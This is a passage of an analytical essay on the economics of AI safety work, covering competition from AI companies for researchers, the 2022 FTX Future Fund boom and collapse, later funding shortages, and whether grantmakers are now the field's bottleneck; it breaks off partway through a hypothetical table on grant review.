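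The lessons of the NIH's funding squeeze may apply to AI safety more strongly than those of its boom. A fellow who starts training because jobs are plentiful takes a smaller risk than a doctoral student who does the same, but AI safety's budget depends on a few donors and can change faster than one set by Congress.

### When AI companies began hiring

When Todd wrote in 2015, a donor who wanted AI safety research had to find a university or non-profit to do it. Two years later, Farquhar's forecast included only about seven safety researchers in companies. Frontier AI companies have since built safety teams and can offer the same researchers higher pay than non-profits do, so philanthropists no longer set the pay for safety research.

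There seems to be no reliable count of how many technical safety researchers the companies employ. Readers of McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* questioned his company figures. One did not understand why he had included Google DeepMind but not other companies with safety teams, and another was surprised by how low his figures were for Anthropic and Google DeepMind. McAleese had based his estimates partly on each company's published research and agreed that they might be too low. The total of 600 could therefore be well below the true number, in which case any company share calculated from it would also be too low.

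Counting papers is not much better. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* measures safety's share of the companies' publications but questions whether this reflects how much safety work they do. Companies need not publish safety work on their own products.

The growth of these companies gives some idea of the competition. Fortune (2026) reports that research and engineering staff have grown by roughly 97 per cent a year at OpenAI, 152 per cent at Anthropic and 27 per cent at Google DeepMind. Most of these staff do not work on safety, but if a ten-person safety team at Anthropic grew at the same rate as the company's research and engineering staff, it would have 25 people after a year and 64 after two. By comparison, McAleese's headcounts for the whole safety field grew by about 40 per cent a year.

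Fellowship records don't show which employers newcomers join. MATS reports that about 80 per cent of its earlier alumni work in the field, but does not separate companies from independent groups. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites a similar estimate by Chris Clay for several programmes, but it doesn't make that distinction either, and Clay himself gave reasons to distrust it. Some people also leave safety altogether. A commenter on one forum had heard that many who trained for safety research ended up making AI more capable, because they found no safety job or none that paid enough. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

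Public evidence on pay is poor too. The EA Crux Project's *AI Talent Market Dynamics*, a wiki page of doubtful reliability, puts pay at safety organisations 30 to 60 per cent below pay for work on AI capabilities. If that is roughly right, a safety organisation would have to raise salaries by 43 to 150 per cent to match, and ten researchers who cost $1.5 million a year would then cost between $2.1 million and $3.75 million.

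Funders could now afford higher pay. A raise of $200,000 a year for each of McAleese's 600 technical researchers would cost $120 million a year, about a third of what Coefficient Giving reported spending on AI safety in 2025 and less than an eighth of what it plans for 2026. Naik's objection is therefore stronger today than when he made it. A lack of money could explain low salaries at small non-profits in 2014, but it explains them less well at organisations that the field's richest funder supports.

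Matching the companies' current salaries might still not be enough, because the companies could raise them again. According to Fortune (2025), Google DeepMind also holds on to some researchers by making them wait six to twelve months before joining a rival company. Researchers also consider more than pay. Jan Leike, a leading safety researcher, left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024 and criticised OpenAI for putting "shiny products" ahead of safety.

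### Access to models and computing power

A company job also gives researchers access to models that a non-profit can't provide by raising salaries. Some safety research requires seeing inside a model, comparing versions from different stages of its training or testing the monitoring that a company uses on it. Outsiders can do much of this on models that developers have published in full, but they need a company's permission to do it on its newest unreleased model.

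Computing power is easier to buy than research talent. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used about 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta together probably used less than half. An independent group with enough money can rent some of the rest, though spare capacity may become scarcer because the largest developers are expanding faster than the supply.

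The claim that extra money only raises wages is weaker when the money can pay for equipment. Romer noted that such a subsidy can increase research without adding researchers, although equipment made up only 5 to 7 per cent of American university research spending. AI research depends far more on computing than that research did on equipment. A donor who pays for a researcher's computing can make the job more attractive and the research more productive, and colleagues won't ask for a matching raise.

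Independent groups can let researchers publish unwelcome results and choose their own questions, which some scientists may value enough to accept less pay. *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 1999) examined that trade-off among firms. A researcher who turns down a non-profit may be responding to the salary or to the lack of access, and these need different remedies. If the problem is access, an agreement with a company may solve it, which would cost a funder little but may be hard to get.

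### Do the companies add to the field or take from it?

One view is that the companies now pay for research that philanthropists would otherwise have to fund. They bring new money and work on the models that matter most, and some of their methods are useful to others. They can also employ people whom the non-profits have no room for, which may help the field because AI safety has far more fellows than new jobs. Something similar happened in biomedicine, where the biotechnology industry was growing while universities had too few permanent posts. *Careers of an elite cohort of U.S. basic life science postdoctoral fellows* followed fellows who started between 1992 and 1994, and found that more of them ended up in industry than in tenured academic research.

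On the other view, the companies take the senior people whom independent groups need to grow. If an independent group loses its research lead, its junior researchers may lose their supervisor and the group may lose its best argument to funders, while the company gains one more member of a large team. Company researchers replace some of the lost supervision by mentoring fellows, and some company staff donate to independent work. An employer can also gain by keeping researchers away from other employers. *Defensive Hiring*, a study of the American economy from 1929 to 2020, argues that established firms sometimes recruit researchers to raise wage costs for potential rivals, and that this works best when higher pay attracts few new researchers. The study is not about AI safety, and a non-profit is hardly a commercial rival. But bidding for senior people would raise non-profits' costs whatever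 the companies intended.

A company also decides what its researchers work on. A person quoted by Fortune in 2026 said that people who had joined DeepMind when it was a research laboratory, before 2023, "were asked to build products for Google". The remark was about researchers in general, but a safety team that reports to the same managers could also be moved towards problems in the next product and away from more distant risks, or from findings that would justify delaying a release.

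The first view seems more plausible for junior researchers and the second for senior ones, since juniors are plentiful and experienced people are not. This is a guess based on the shortages described in the last section, because the data needed to test it are missing.

| What to look at | If companies mainly add research | If companies mainly take it from others |
|---|---|---|
| Previous jobs of senior company safety staff | Mostly other machine-learning work | Mostly non-profits and university safety groups |
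| A group that has lost a leader to a company | It finds a successor within months | It shrinks, stops taking juniors or closes |
| Candidates who refuse non-profit jobs | Few go to company safety teams | Many do, and cite pay or access |
| A researcher's topics before and after moving | Much the same, and still published | Closer to products, and published less |
| What happens when a company cuts a safety team | The research largely stops | Members join independent groups and continue it |

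None of these records would settle the question alone. A researcher might change topic on joining a company because better models made new work possible, and people who leave one company may go to another, as Leike did. Interviews with the researchers who moved could help separate these reasons, especially if they were asked what they would have done without the company's offer.

A funder could test the pay objection more directly by advertising ten senior posts at independent groups for $500,000 a year each, with enough computing power, and similar posts elsewhere at the usual salary. The ten salaries would total $5 million a year. If the higher offer attracted experienced people from outside AI safety, Naik would have been right about those jobs. If it attracted only people already working at other safety groups, the money would have raised wages and moved the shortage to those groups.

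## What happened when funding surged in 2022 and then collapsed?

In February 2022 a new donor, the FTX Future Fund, began giving money to AI safety on a scale that only Open Philanthropy had reached before. Less than nine months later it had no money left to give. Researchers' abilities change little in nine months, so the episode is close to a natural experiment in which a field's funding changes while its people stay the same. The experiment is imperfect because share prices also fell in 2022 and newcomers kept entering the field.

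### The Future Fund's first four months

The FTX Future Fund, which got most of its money from FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried, planned to distribute at least $100 million in 2022 and thought it could in principle distribute $1 billion. *EA Updates for April 2022* (2022), a monthly digest, said these plans would put the fund on a similar level to Open Philanthropy. The fund hoped to find projects that could start small and later absorb very large sums, and it treated its first year as a test of ways to give money away quickly.

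The FTX Future Fund tried three ways of making grants. Its staff chose some themselves, and an open call gave anyone three weeks to apply. The fund also gave budgets to "regrantors", people outside the fund who could recommend grants. *The Future Fund's Regranting Program* (FTX Future Fund, 2022) describes an initial group of 21, whose budgets ranged from $250,000 to a few million dollars and expired after six months. Staff did not publish the regrantors' names, and screened their proposals mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest. By April there were more than 100 regrantors.

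The Future Fund's June 2022 update gives the results up to the middle of that month. The figures are rounded, so they do not add up exactly.

| Method | Grants and investments | Total | Of which AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | 168 | $31 million | $11 million |
| Open call | 69 | $26 million | $5 million |
| The fund's own staff | 25 | $73 million | $5 million |
| All | 262 | $132 million | $20 million |

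AI therefore received about 15 per cent of the money, less than went to biological risk or the growth of effective altruism. But 76 of the 262 grants were for AI, and regrantors made 60 of those 76. More than 30 regrants paid for training or a change of career, and more than 20 gave students between $3,000 and $20,000 for summer research or study, mostly in AI safety. In biosecurity, one regrantor noticed a law student's paper and offered to pay him to work on policy full time. The fund approved the grant within 24 hours, and the student turned down a law firm.

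So money did bring in people, at least junior ones. The fund had more trouble finding founders. It had hoped that entrepreneurs from outside the field would answer the open call, but most of the applications it liked came from people already working on its causes or active in effective altruism. Some applicants asked for tens or hundreds of millions of dollars at once, but the fund wanted projects to show they worked before they grew. The open call also took staff about twice as long as they had hoped, and they had no plans to repeat it soon.

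The regrantors didn't run short of money either. By mid-June they had used $31 million of the more than $100 million they had for the trial, and over half of them had made no grants. At that pace they would have spent perhaps $60 million to $75 million by the end of September.

All this supports the view that people who could start and judge projects were scarcer than money. But one commenter on the update pointed out that three weeks is a short time for someone with a full-time job to plan a new organisation. Another followed both effective altruism and Bankman-Fried online but first heard of the fund in mid-April, after the call had closed.

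### How much FTX added to AI safety

Estimates from the funders' public grant records give these totals for AI safety in 2022.

| Funder | AI safety grants in 2022 |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | about $73 million |
| FTX Future Fund, February to August | about $32 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | about $7 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund | about $5 million |

FTX supplied about 27 per cent of the $117 million, though its true share may be lower because some recipients were never paid. The comparison is also rough because Open Philanthropy often commits several years' money in a single grant.

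The fund's plans probably affected people's decisions more than its grants did. If it had reached $1 billion a year and kept giving 15 per cent to AI, AI safety would have received $150 million a year, twice what Open Philanthropy gave the field in 2022. Anyone deciding that summer whether to leave a job had good reason to expect plentiful funding for years.

### November 2022

The Future Fund's whole team resigned on 10 November, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. They warned of "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor" in a letter quoted in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022).

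Reuters' *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (2023) reports that Korbinian Kettnaker started a doctorate in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge in October 2022, counting on a $158,000 grant from the Future Fund. The money had not arrived when FTX failed. His college gave him until the end of January to find another source, and he left on 1 February.

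People who had already been paid might have to return the money, so they could not safely spend it. Under US bankruptcy law, a court can order the return of payments made in the 90 days before a filing, which for FTX meant since mid-August 2022. In February 2023 FTX asked those it had paid to send the money back, and threatened legal action against those who didn't. A lawyer told Reuters that about a dozen people who had received between $100,000 and $2 million had contacted him. None he had spoken to had received a formal demand, but FTX had two years from its filing to make one.

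In *Some comments on recent FTX-related events*, published on the day of the resignations, Karnofsky announced that Open Philanthropy would pause most new longtermist commitments, including those on AI, for about a month. It would still honour existing commitments and prevent harmful disruption at the groups it mainly supported. He expected to set a higher standard for grants afterwards, partly because FTX's grantees would now be applying too. He also gave two reasons unrelated to FTX. Open Philanthropy's capital had shrunk with the stock market, and more people were seeking money.

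Readers disagreed about how much of the FTX-funded work to rescue. One wanted Open Philanthropy to spend considerably more for a year or so. Another replied that an FTX grant did not prove a project was worth keeping, and suggested three months of funding to help people in the weakest projects move on. In *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees*, Open Philanthropy invited stranded grantees to apply, but told them that it would judge them by the same standard as everyone else and that the standard would probably rise.

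To set the new standard, Open Philanthropy's staff ranked nearly all the longtermist grants they had made in the previous 18 months, along with some made by funders connected to FTX. They ranked one grant above another if they would choose it when they could make only one of the two. They then estimated how much they could spend each year if their capital had to last 20 to 50 years, and used that to set a cutoff. According to Open Philanthropy, about 40 per cent of its own past spending would have qualified outright and another 30 per cent under certain conditions, such as the grant taking little time to investigate. Karnofsky's best single estimate of the share that would have qualified was 55 per cent.

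He nevertheless expected total longtermist spending to stay flat or rise, because so many more good projects now needed money. If spending stayed flat, projects new to Open Philanthropy would replace nearly half of those it had been funding. Some of its grantees could therefore lose their funding because of FTX's collapse, even if FTX had never funded them.

### The Long-Term Future Fund in 2023

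People with small projects often applied to the Long-Term Future Fund instead. It made 34 grants worth about $1.3 million in 2020, and 263 worth about $9.1 million in the year to March 2023. Bergal (2023), the fund's departing chair, wrote in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that the collapse had brought more applications and made each decision harder, because rejected applicants now had fewer other places to apply. The fund's managers mostly worked 3 to 10 hours a week around other jobs, and applicants waited an average of 54 days for a reply.

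By August 2023 the fund was also short of money. Parikh and Zhang (2023), who helped to run it, wanted to give away $1 million a month but expected only about $700,000 from individual donors over the next six months. They blamed this on the losses at FTX and on weak technology shares and cryptocurrencies. Open Philanthropy had stopped guaranteeing money to the fund, partly because both sides wanted the fund to be more independent. It offered to give $2 for every $1 that others gave, up to $3.5 million.

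The fund's managers scored applications from −5 to +5 and approved those above a threshold. Zhang and Parikh published the threshold for each period and what it would cost to fund every application above it, based on the applications the fund was receiving in 2023.

| Period | Score needed | Cost of six months' grants at 2023 levels of demand |
|---|---|---|
| Before November 2022 | 2.0 | $7.5 million |
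| November 2022 to July 2023 | 2.5 | $5 million |
| After July 2023 | 2.9 | between $1 million and $5 million |

They also described a typical borderline applicant as a recent graduate of a leading university with some experience and a mentor who likes the project. The applicant wants a stipend for independent research that the fund's managers do not find especially compelling, and would have narrowly passed in October 2022 but narrowly failed by December.

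Less money was only part of the reason. The fund had never spent $7.5 million in six months while the threshold was 2.0, because too few applications had met it. But the field had trained more people just as the money to employ them ran out, and by 2023 the fund was receiving more and better applications. Oliver Habryka, one of its managers, attributed the change partly to MATS fellows who wanted to continue research they had begun on the programme.

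Another manager, Lawrence Chan, wanted to fund between a third and a half of a batch of AI safety applications he had read, but the Long-Term Future Fund was on course to support far fewer. By mid-September, donations and the match had brought in $3.3 million, enough for about $550,000 a month. EA Funds (2023), which houses the fund, reported in December that donors had used up the whole match. But late that year the fund was still turning down promising applications for lack of money.

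The timing of the money mattered as well as the amount. Parikh guessed that $100 in August would do as much good as $140 three months later. A colleague doubted the exact numbers, and a prospective donor found the implied rate of return hard to believe. If the rate was right, the donor asked, why not pay researchers in instalments and fund 14 later instead of 10 now? The reply was that people on three-month contracts would spend much of their time looking for other jobs, some would leave for universities or companies, and project leaders would struggle to hire. On this account, a field that funds many people through individual grants loses a good deal when the same sum arrives unpredictably.

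Some people had given up secure jobs before the collapse. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum recalled in 2026 that many had stopped earning to give and started AI safety organisations, but a few months later the money was gone and far more people were competing for what remained. The commenter guessed that perhaps hundreds had made sacrifices they would not have made without FTX. Nobody seems to have counted them. The fund's records show dozens of grants for training and career changes by mid-June, so a total in the hundreds is possible, but it would have to include many people who changed careers hoping for a grant they never received.

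### From surplus to shortage with the same people

In July 2021, Todd expected the funding overhang to last at least another five years, but it ended about 16 months later. A commenter on Karnofsky's November post noted that the people, the project ideas and the capacity to assess them had not changed, so an extra dollar should now do an unusual amount of good. The ratio in the worked example at the start of this account fell for the same reason when the donor withdrew.

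FTX's collapse alone does not explain the size of the reversal, because FTX had supplied only about a quarter of the grants in the table above. Open Philanthropy still expected to spend billions of dollars on its longtermist causes over the coming decades. Karnofsky estimated that it could roughly double its spending before it was on course to use up its capital within about 20 years. Applicants were short of money in 2023 partly because their main funder had decided to make its money last. A donor with the same capital who expected the decisive years for AI to come soon could have spent it faster and found that people were still scarcer than money.

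The shortage of money also hit newcomers on small grants, who had very little protection, harder than established groups that relied on Open Philanthropy, which had some. Certain kinds of people were scarce throughout. The Future Fund could find few founders even in spring 2022, when money was plentiful, and Bergal reported in 2023 that the Long-Term Future Fund had long struggled to recruit managers who understood technical AI safety.

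So the claim that AI safety has a lasting shortage of talent holds for founders and for people who can judge research, but not for the junior researchers many people had in mind when they heard it.

### Recovery and dependence on one funder

Other funders soon replaced part of the lost money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $13 million to AI safety in its first round of 2023, nearly twice its total for all of 2022. The US National Science Foundation announced $20 million for AI safety research over two years, a quarter of it from Open Philanthropy.

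But the field had also grown rapidly after ChatGPT, and Todd (2025), in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now*, thought that funding had not kept pace. Good Ventures, on Open Philanthropy's advice, provided more than half of philanthropic funding for AI safety, and often 80 per cent of the budgets of the groups it supported. Todd, who had argued ten years earlier that the field needed people more than donations, now told donors that this might be an especially good time to give.

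Todd's main reason was that Good Ventures had withdrawn from several kinds of work. Open Philanthropy had announced in 2024 that Good Ventures, its funder, would leave a handful of areas, which made up less than 5 per cent of its yearly giving, and would not enter new ones for the time being. Todd wrote that the work it had stopped funding included many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on whether AI systems might be conscious, outreach in secondary schools, and organisations in the rationality community, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the discussion site LessWrong.

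There were other gaps in funding. Good Ventures could not pay for political campaigns because it is a foundation. Many think tanks outside the United States did not want to appear influenced by an American organisation. Todd also believed that Open Philanthropy was giving too little to technical research groups, partly because it had struggled to hire people to assess them.

Todd guessed that many groups in these categories could reach only about a quarter of the available philanthropic money. In the latest round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which he had advised, he estimated that they faced a standard 1.5 to 3 times higher than other groups. The fund had planned to give $5 million to $15 million and gave more than $19 million, which still did not fill all the gaps. Todd was recommending particular causes to donors, so his multiples are best treated as one adviser's impression. Still,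 they show how a cut of under 5 per cent to one donor's budget can leave the few groups it affects severely short of money.

The boundaries of what Good Ventures would fund were never entirely clear. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, an Open Philanthropy employee disputed the claim that Good Ventures avoided all policy work even slightly right of centre, and thought its limits might shift. They did shift in October 2025, when Good Ventures became willing to fund research on the moral status of AI systems again, and to consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work case by case.

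Open Philanthropy called such heavy reliance on one funder a "structural risk", and Dustin Moskovitz agreed. In the discussion after the 2024 announcement, Habryka complained that Open Philanthropy had discouraged his attempts to bring in other funders and declined to support them. Another commenter thought it natural for Jaan Tallinn to pay for those projects, since they distributed his money. Moskovitz told Habryka that FTX's arrival had felt like the beginning of a field with many donors, and that he had started worrying about reliance on one funder again as soon as FTX was gone. He accepted a good deal of responsibility for the lost time.

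A second donor would have given the field only limited protection in 2022 anyway. FTX failed in the same year that falling technology shares reduced Open Philanthropy's capital, and small donors who had made their money in technology or cryptocurrency also gave less. A new donor protects the field less if its fortune tends to fall at the same time as other donors' fortunes.

### Harm from speed and harm from stopping

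Nathan Young posted *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?* on LessWrong in November 2026 because he suspected that the field was entering a similar period (Young, 2026). He had heard that groups of friends began to perform for regrantors in the hope of money, and that at least one regrantor had funded people they found attractive. Austin Chen replied that he thought the main errors were ones of omission. Young's stories are second-hand, and the discussion had only five comments, all by Young and Chen.

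These complaints are about giving money away quickly with little supervision, and others had made similar ones before. A former manager of the Long-Term Future Fund said in a comment on Bergal's post that they had grown sceptical of money that moved mostly within existing social circles.

However, there is little evidence that the speed wasted much money. In June 2022 the Future Fund's staff thought that few regrants looked wasteful, and that they would probably have been happy to make about 80 per cent of them by value themselves. This is weak reassurance, because they were assessing their own programme after four months. They had planned a systematic review for October, and the fund collapsed the following month.

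The best-documented harm came from the sudden stop in funding. If the Future Fund had spent just as fast but given a year's notice before closing, Kettnaker could have finished his first year and looked for another source of money. Open Philanthropy could have considered the projects that lost funding without suspending most of its own decisions. If the fund had spent slowly and still stopped overnight, fewer people would have lost their income, but each would have been just as badly off. Spending quickly increased the number of people exposed, much as the rapid doubling of the NIH budget did for young biomedical scientists.

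The two harms need different remedies. Publishing regrantors' names may reduce favouritism, but it would not have paid the stranded grantees. Chen's Manifund publishes the names of the regrantors in its own programme, so others can see who is funding whom. In 2022 some forum users had defended secrecy, arguing that applicants would flood known regrantors with requests and flatter them. Chen respected that reasoning but doubted that secrecy had worked.

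Young also proposes paying for independent investigations of major donors, which might give grantees some warning before funding suddenly stops. Someone would still need to hold reserves to support them when it does. The Long-Term Future Fund generally evens out its spending over months but not over years, so it lowers its threshold for funding after a windfall and raises it after a bad year. It adopted this policy because donors had complained about funds that left their money unspent, and because its managers did not think they were good at predicting future donations. But the policy passes each swing in donations on to applicants, who are usually less able to absorb it than a fund is. A new donor who wanted to spend quickly could avoid much of this problem by setting aside the full cost of each grant, out of reach of the donor's own creditors, before telling anyone to leave a job.

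## Are grantmakers now the scarce people?

In March 2019, soon after the pseudonymous account of a year of failed job applications appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, another member, Toon Alfrink (2019), offered an explanation in *EA is vetting-constrained*. He pointed out that the movement had billions of dollars and a surplus of able people. He estimated that at least 10 to 20 young organisations would gladly use the money to hire them, and he knew five of the founders himself. He thought these organisations couldn't get the money and hire the applicants until someone judged the founders' proposals.

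Alfrink thought funders might have turned these founders away because they had examined the projects and found them too weak, or because they had no time to examine them and refusing was the safe choice. He suspected both, and gave two examples of the second. One project reached an interview before the funder admitted that it lacked the expertise to evaluate the work and was relying on references. Another approached at least four funders. Three deferred to the fourth, which put off its decision from November to December, then until after the holidays, and had still not answered.

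The grantmakers who replied agreed only in part. The manager of the EA Meta Fund, which supported projects to build the movement, had time to spare because fewer people had applied than expected. About half the applications were clearly too weak and about a quarter were borderline, and further work on the borderline ones only confirmed the manager's first impression. A grantmaker at Open Philanthropy thought the easy grants had already been made, and that each remaining one took more work because the founders often had a vague idea and needed help to sharpen it or find a team. A third commenter expected extra staff to help less than Alfrink hoped, because new staff would still need to consult a few very busy experts about any ambitious project. By these accounts, the shortage was of people who could help build a project, and hiring more people to read applications would not end it.

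### What a grantmaker does

Some of the work begins when an application arrives. The grantmaker reads it, questions the applicant, talks to people who have worked with them, and writes a recommendation for whoever approves the money. Julian Hazell, who spent two and a half years at Coefficient Giving, calls this "passive grantmaking" in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026). Besides accepting or rejecting an application, a grantmaker can ask for a larger budget for one part of a plan and a smaller one for another, or release the second half of the money only when the project reaches a milestone. One grantmaker told 80,000 Hours that he looks first for reasons to say no, so that weak applicants get a quick answer and he has more time for strong ones.

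In "active grantmaking", the funder first decides what the field lacks and then looks for someone to provide it. The grantmaker may write a plan for a new organisation and pitch it to possible founders, or persuade an existing group to take on something new. Hazell, for example, suggested that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, should start a fellowship in practical policy skills. The institute had already considered this, and his advice and a grant led it to go ahead.

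Many grants fall between the two. Jake Mendel, who joined Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team in late 2024, says a researcher once asked him for $10,000 of computing for one experiment. After several conversations, Mendel gave the researcher and a colleague $1 million for a much larger project in software verification, which means proving mathematically that a program does what it should. They founded a company and say they probably would not have tried something so ambitious without the grant.

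Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Coefficient's work on AI governance, sorts its grants into applications, renewals and new organisations that it helps to create. He writes in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (Muehlhauser, 2026) that the last kind needs far more staff time per dollar. Kim (2026) explains in *What's wrong with grantmaking?* that grantmakers spend this time working out what is missing, thinking of people who could fill the gap, and persuading them to consider leaving their jobs. Sometimes grantmakers discover that a person is unsuitable only after that person has agreed and applied.

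To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that renewing a $3 million grant takes 40 hours. Each attempt to create an organisation takes 200 hours and half of them fail, so each success takes 400 hours on average, and each new organisation starts with $2 million. In 1,200 hours, a grantmaker could renew 30 grants worth $90 million or create three organisations worth $6 million. Creating the organisations might still be the better use of that time if the renewals would have gone through anyway with less attention. The amount of money a grantmaker moves is therefore a poor measure of how useful they are, although most of the evidence on the shortage is about money moved.

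### Staff, grants and money per head

The most detailed figures come from Mendel's team. In *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* (Mendel, 2025), he reports that the team made $40 million of grants in 2024 and would make over $140 million in 2025. Its headcount had tripled in a year, and by November 2025 it had three grant investigators:

$140 million ÷ 3 = about $47 million each

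If the team tripled from one investigator a year earlier, that person handled about $40 million. Mendel adds that the team thought its impact per dollar had stayed about the same. If the team was right, the second and third investigators were as useful as the first, and the team was not yet running out of good grants.

But the people judging the impact had chosen the grants themselves, and Mendel wrote the post to attract applicants. Most of the 2025 grants had also had less than a year to produce anything. Coefficient was raising its overall spending on AI safety, so technical grants might have grown a good deal even with a smaller team. A colleague commented under the post that, without Mendel, Coefficient would have made fewer and worse grants for theoretical work and for interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models), because nobody else on the team knew those areas as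 well.

Hazell estimates that 30 to 60 people in the world investigate and recommend AI safety grants full time. He spent 20 minutes on the estimate and has little confidence in it. Adding programme leaders and advisers brings his total to between 70 and 90. If the narrower group directs $1 billion this year, each person is responsible for an average of $17 million to $33 million. Hazell thinks money is growing faster than the number of people who can direct it. Coefficient's programme staff for catastrophic risks grew by a factor of 2 to 2.5 between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025, while its yearly AI safety grants grew almost fivefold. When Hazell worked at Coefficient, he regularly saw proposals fail or wait too long because nobody had time for them, even though they looked good enough to fund.

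Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists expected giving and staff numbers for individual funders as of 1 November. Many of its figures are best guesses, and its staff numbers include people in support roles.

| Funder | Expected AI safety giving in 2026 | Staff | Giving per staff member |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $40 million | 1 | $40 million |
| Coefficient Giving | $1 billion | 75 | $13 million |
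| Longview Philanthropy | $200 million | 18 | $11 million |
| Macroscopic | $100 million | 11 | $9 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $64 million | 10, plus 12 part-time evaluators | $6 million |
| Manifund | $8 million | 2 | $4 million |

Coefficient's figure rises to $23 million if only the 43 people on its AI grant teams are counted. The figures in the last column vary tenfold, which suggests that there is no fixed ratio of money to grantmakers. A funder that makes large grants to groups it already knows can manage with very few staff.

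In May 2026 Muehlhauser wrote that a new AI grantmaker at Coefficient would probably move over $30 million in the first year, and plausibly over $100 million. He also wrote that Coefficient regularly hired fewer people per round than it had planned, and that the money each missing person would have moved usually sat in an account for another year. Mendel had been the only candidate left when he received his offer.

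A hire is worth less than $30 million, however, because money that isn't granted this year can still be granted later. If a year's delay makes a grant a fifth less useful, granting $30 million one year sooner gains the equivalent of $6 million. That is still many times a plausible salary, so by Todd's ratio Coefficient would be very short of grantmakers. The gain is smaller if existing staff could have moved the money by checking grants less carefully. The $30 million figure is also hard to reconcile with Muehlhauser's plans for his own team, where new staff would probably spend most of their time on strategy and on finding founders, which move the least money per hour.

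### Why good organisations still lack money

The blogger Scott Alexander asked Hazell in April why funders did not simply hire some of the many bright young people who wanted to work for them. Hazell replied that it was harder to find people with perhaps six or more years' experience who could manage others and set strategy. Funders also hesitate to give a newcomer influence over large sums, because a busy manager cannot check a grant recommendation as easily as a piece of research. He added that Coefficient had probably hired too slowly.

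Alexander raised the matter again under Muehlhauser's post. He wrote that funders who wanted only experienced people should say so in their advertisements. He was also puzzled that money was going unspent, since he could name five organisations, including Apollo Research and MATS, that he thought could each use an extra $10 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund hires people who know the field, sometimes including him, as temporary evaluators. They investigate for a month or two and then direct millions of dollars to groups like these. Alexander argued that if this works, Coefficient should be able to do it too, and if the work is too hard for temporary evaluators, the fund should stop using them.

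Muehlhauser partly disagreed with Hazell about experience. Several people had joined his team straight from university and soon granted a lot of money, though he could hire only a limited number of them before he needed more managers. He then gave four reasons why an organisation that Coefficient thinks well of may still be short of money.

| Reason | What is scarce |
|---|---|
| The organisation wants money from other funders, so as not to rely on Coefficient | Other donors' money |
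| It could use more, but not well enough to meet Coefficient's standard | Nothing, if the standard is right |
| Its needs have grown since its last grant, and Coefficient can't recheck every grantee every few months | Grantmakers |
| It is waiting for Coefficient to consider a renewal or expansion | Grantmakers |

More staff would help in the last two cases but not in the first, which results from the field's dependence on one funder. The second is a decision about where to set the standard. Outsiders cannot tell how many organisations belong in each row. One reader suggested that Coefficient tell the Survival and Flourishing Fund which reason applied to which applicant. This would take little effort and would let the fund's evaluators concentrate on groups that Coefficient liked but had no time to examine.

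Muehlhauser also pointed out that the fund mostly responds to applications, whereas his new staff would spend much of their time creating projects. This is a fair answer to Alexander's dilemma, because temporary evaluators could be good at reviewing applications but unable to create projects. But it also implies that funders can get applications reviewed without hiring many full-time grantmakers. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round of 2026, 12 part-time evaluators recommended $63 million across 115 grants, or about $5.3 million per evaluator. However, according to Manifund, the fund's administrators acknowledged confusion, late decisions and a backlash from some evaluators, and did not go ahead with some of the recommended grants.

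Alexander has faced the same limit in his own grants programme, which is not confined to AI safety and funded 42 of 654 applications in 2025. In *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), he told rejected applicants that many of them had great ideas, and that he had sometimes turned these down because he could not evaluate them in enough depth.

### Twenty-eight workers per grantmaker

Another critic under Muehlhauser's post tried to check the shortage with arithmetic. Extending McAleese's headcounts to 2026 gives about 1,400 people in AI safety, and the critic took 50 grantmakers from Hazell's range:

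1,400 ÷ 50 = 28 workers per grantmaker

If an average organisation has ten staff, each grantmaker looks after about three organisations. Many of the 1,400 work for companies or governments and need no grant, and many grants are renewals that should be quick. The critic expected a typical grantmaker to handle many more organisations, and asked what was missing from the calculation.

A Coefficient grantmaker, speaking personally, answered that 1,400 was probably too low and objected to the comparison itself. Because grantmakers bring people into the field, the grantmaker argued, their number should be compared with the number of people who could be working on AI safety if funded. Renewals can also deserve time. For example, one colleague worked closely with a grantee, Heron AI Security, on a list of pressing problems in information security, and Heron then started new programmes to address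 them.

This did not persuade the critic. Almost anyone could in principle work on AI safety, so the proposed comparison would justify any number of grantmakers. The critic thought that if money was plentiful and good projects were few, some grantmakers might do more good by leaving to run projects themselves.

The objection to the alternative measure is sound, but 28 is an average and does not show what one more grantmaker would add. Planned spending is more informative. Spread over 1,400 people, $1 billion is more than $700,000 each, far above most of their salaries. Some of the money will cover several years or pay for computing, but much of it will have to go to people and projects that are not yet in the field, and somebody has to find them.

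Whether the field needs more grantmakers therefore depends largely on how well active grantmaking works. Another reader made this point and expected active grantmaking to be very hard, because most attempts to build up a field are. That reader had seen no evidence that would justify confidence. Coefficient's staff have offered examples of success. Besides the software company and the policy fellowship, one of them told 80,000 Hours about two researchers who were leaving a large AI company with other job offers. Coefficient gave them seed money quickly enough for them to start an organisation instead. Hazell says many of the most impressive cases are too sensitive to publish. Coefficient's staff chose these examples from their own work, and nobody seems to have published how many possible founders Coefficient approached, how many of them started something, and how many of those projects did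 well.

### Checking grants less carefully

Other readers wondered why a funder that lacked the time to vet grants for all its money did not vet each one more quickly. The answer depends on the effects of a bad grant. In a hypothetical example, a grantmaker has 1,000 hours and can review proposals carefully or quickly.

| | Careful review | Quick review |
|---|---|---|
| Hours per grant | 50 | 25 |
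| Grants made | 20 | 40 |
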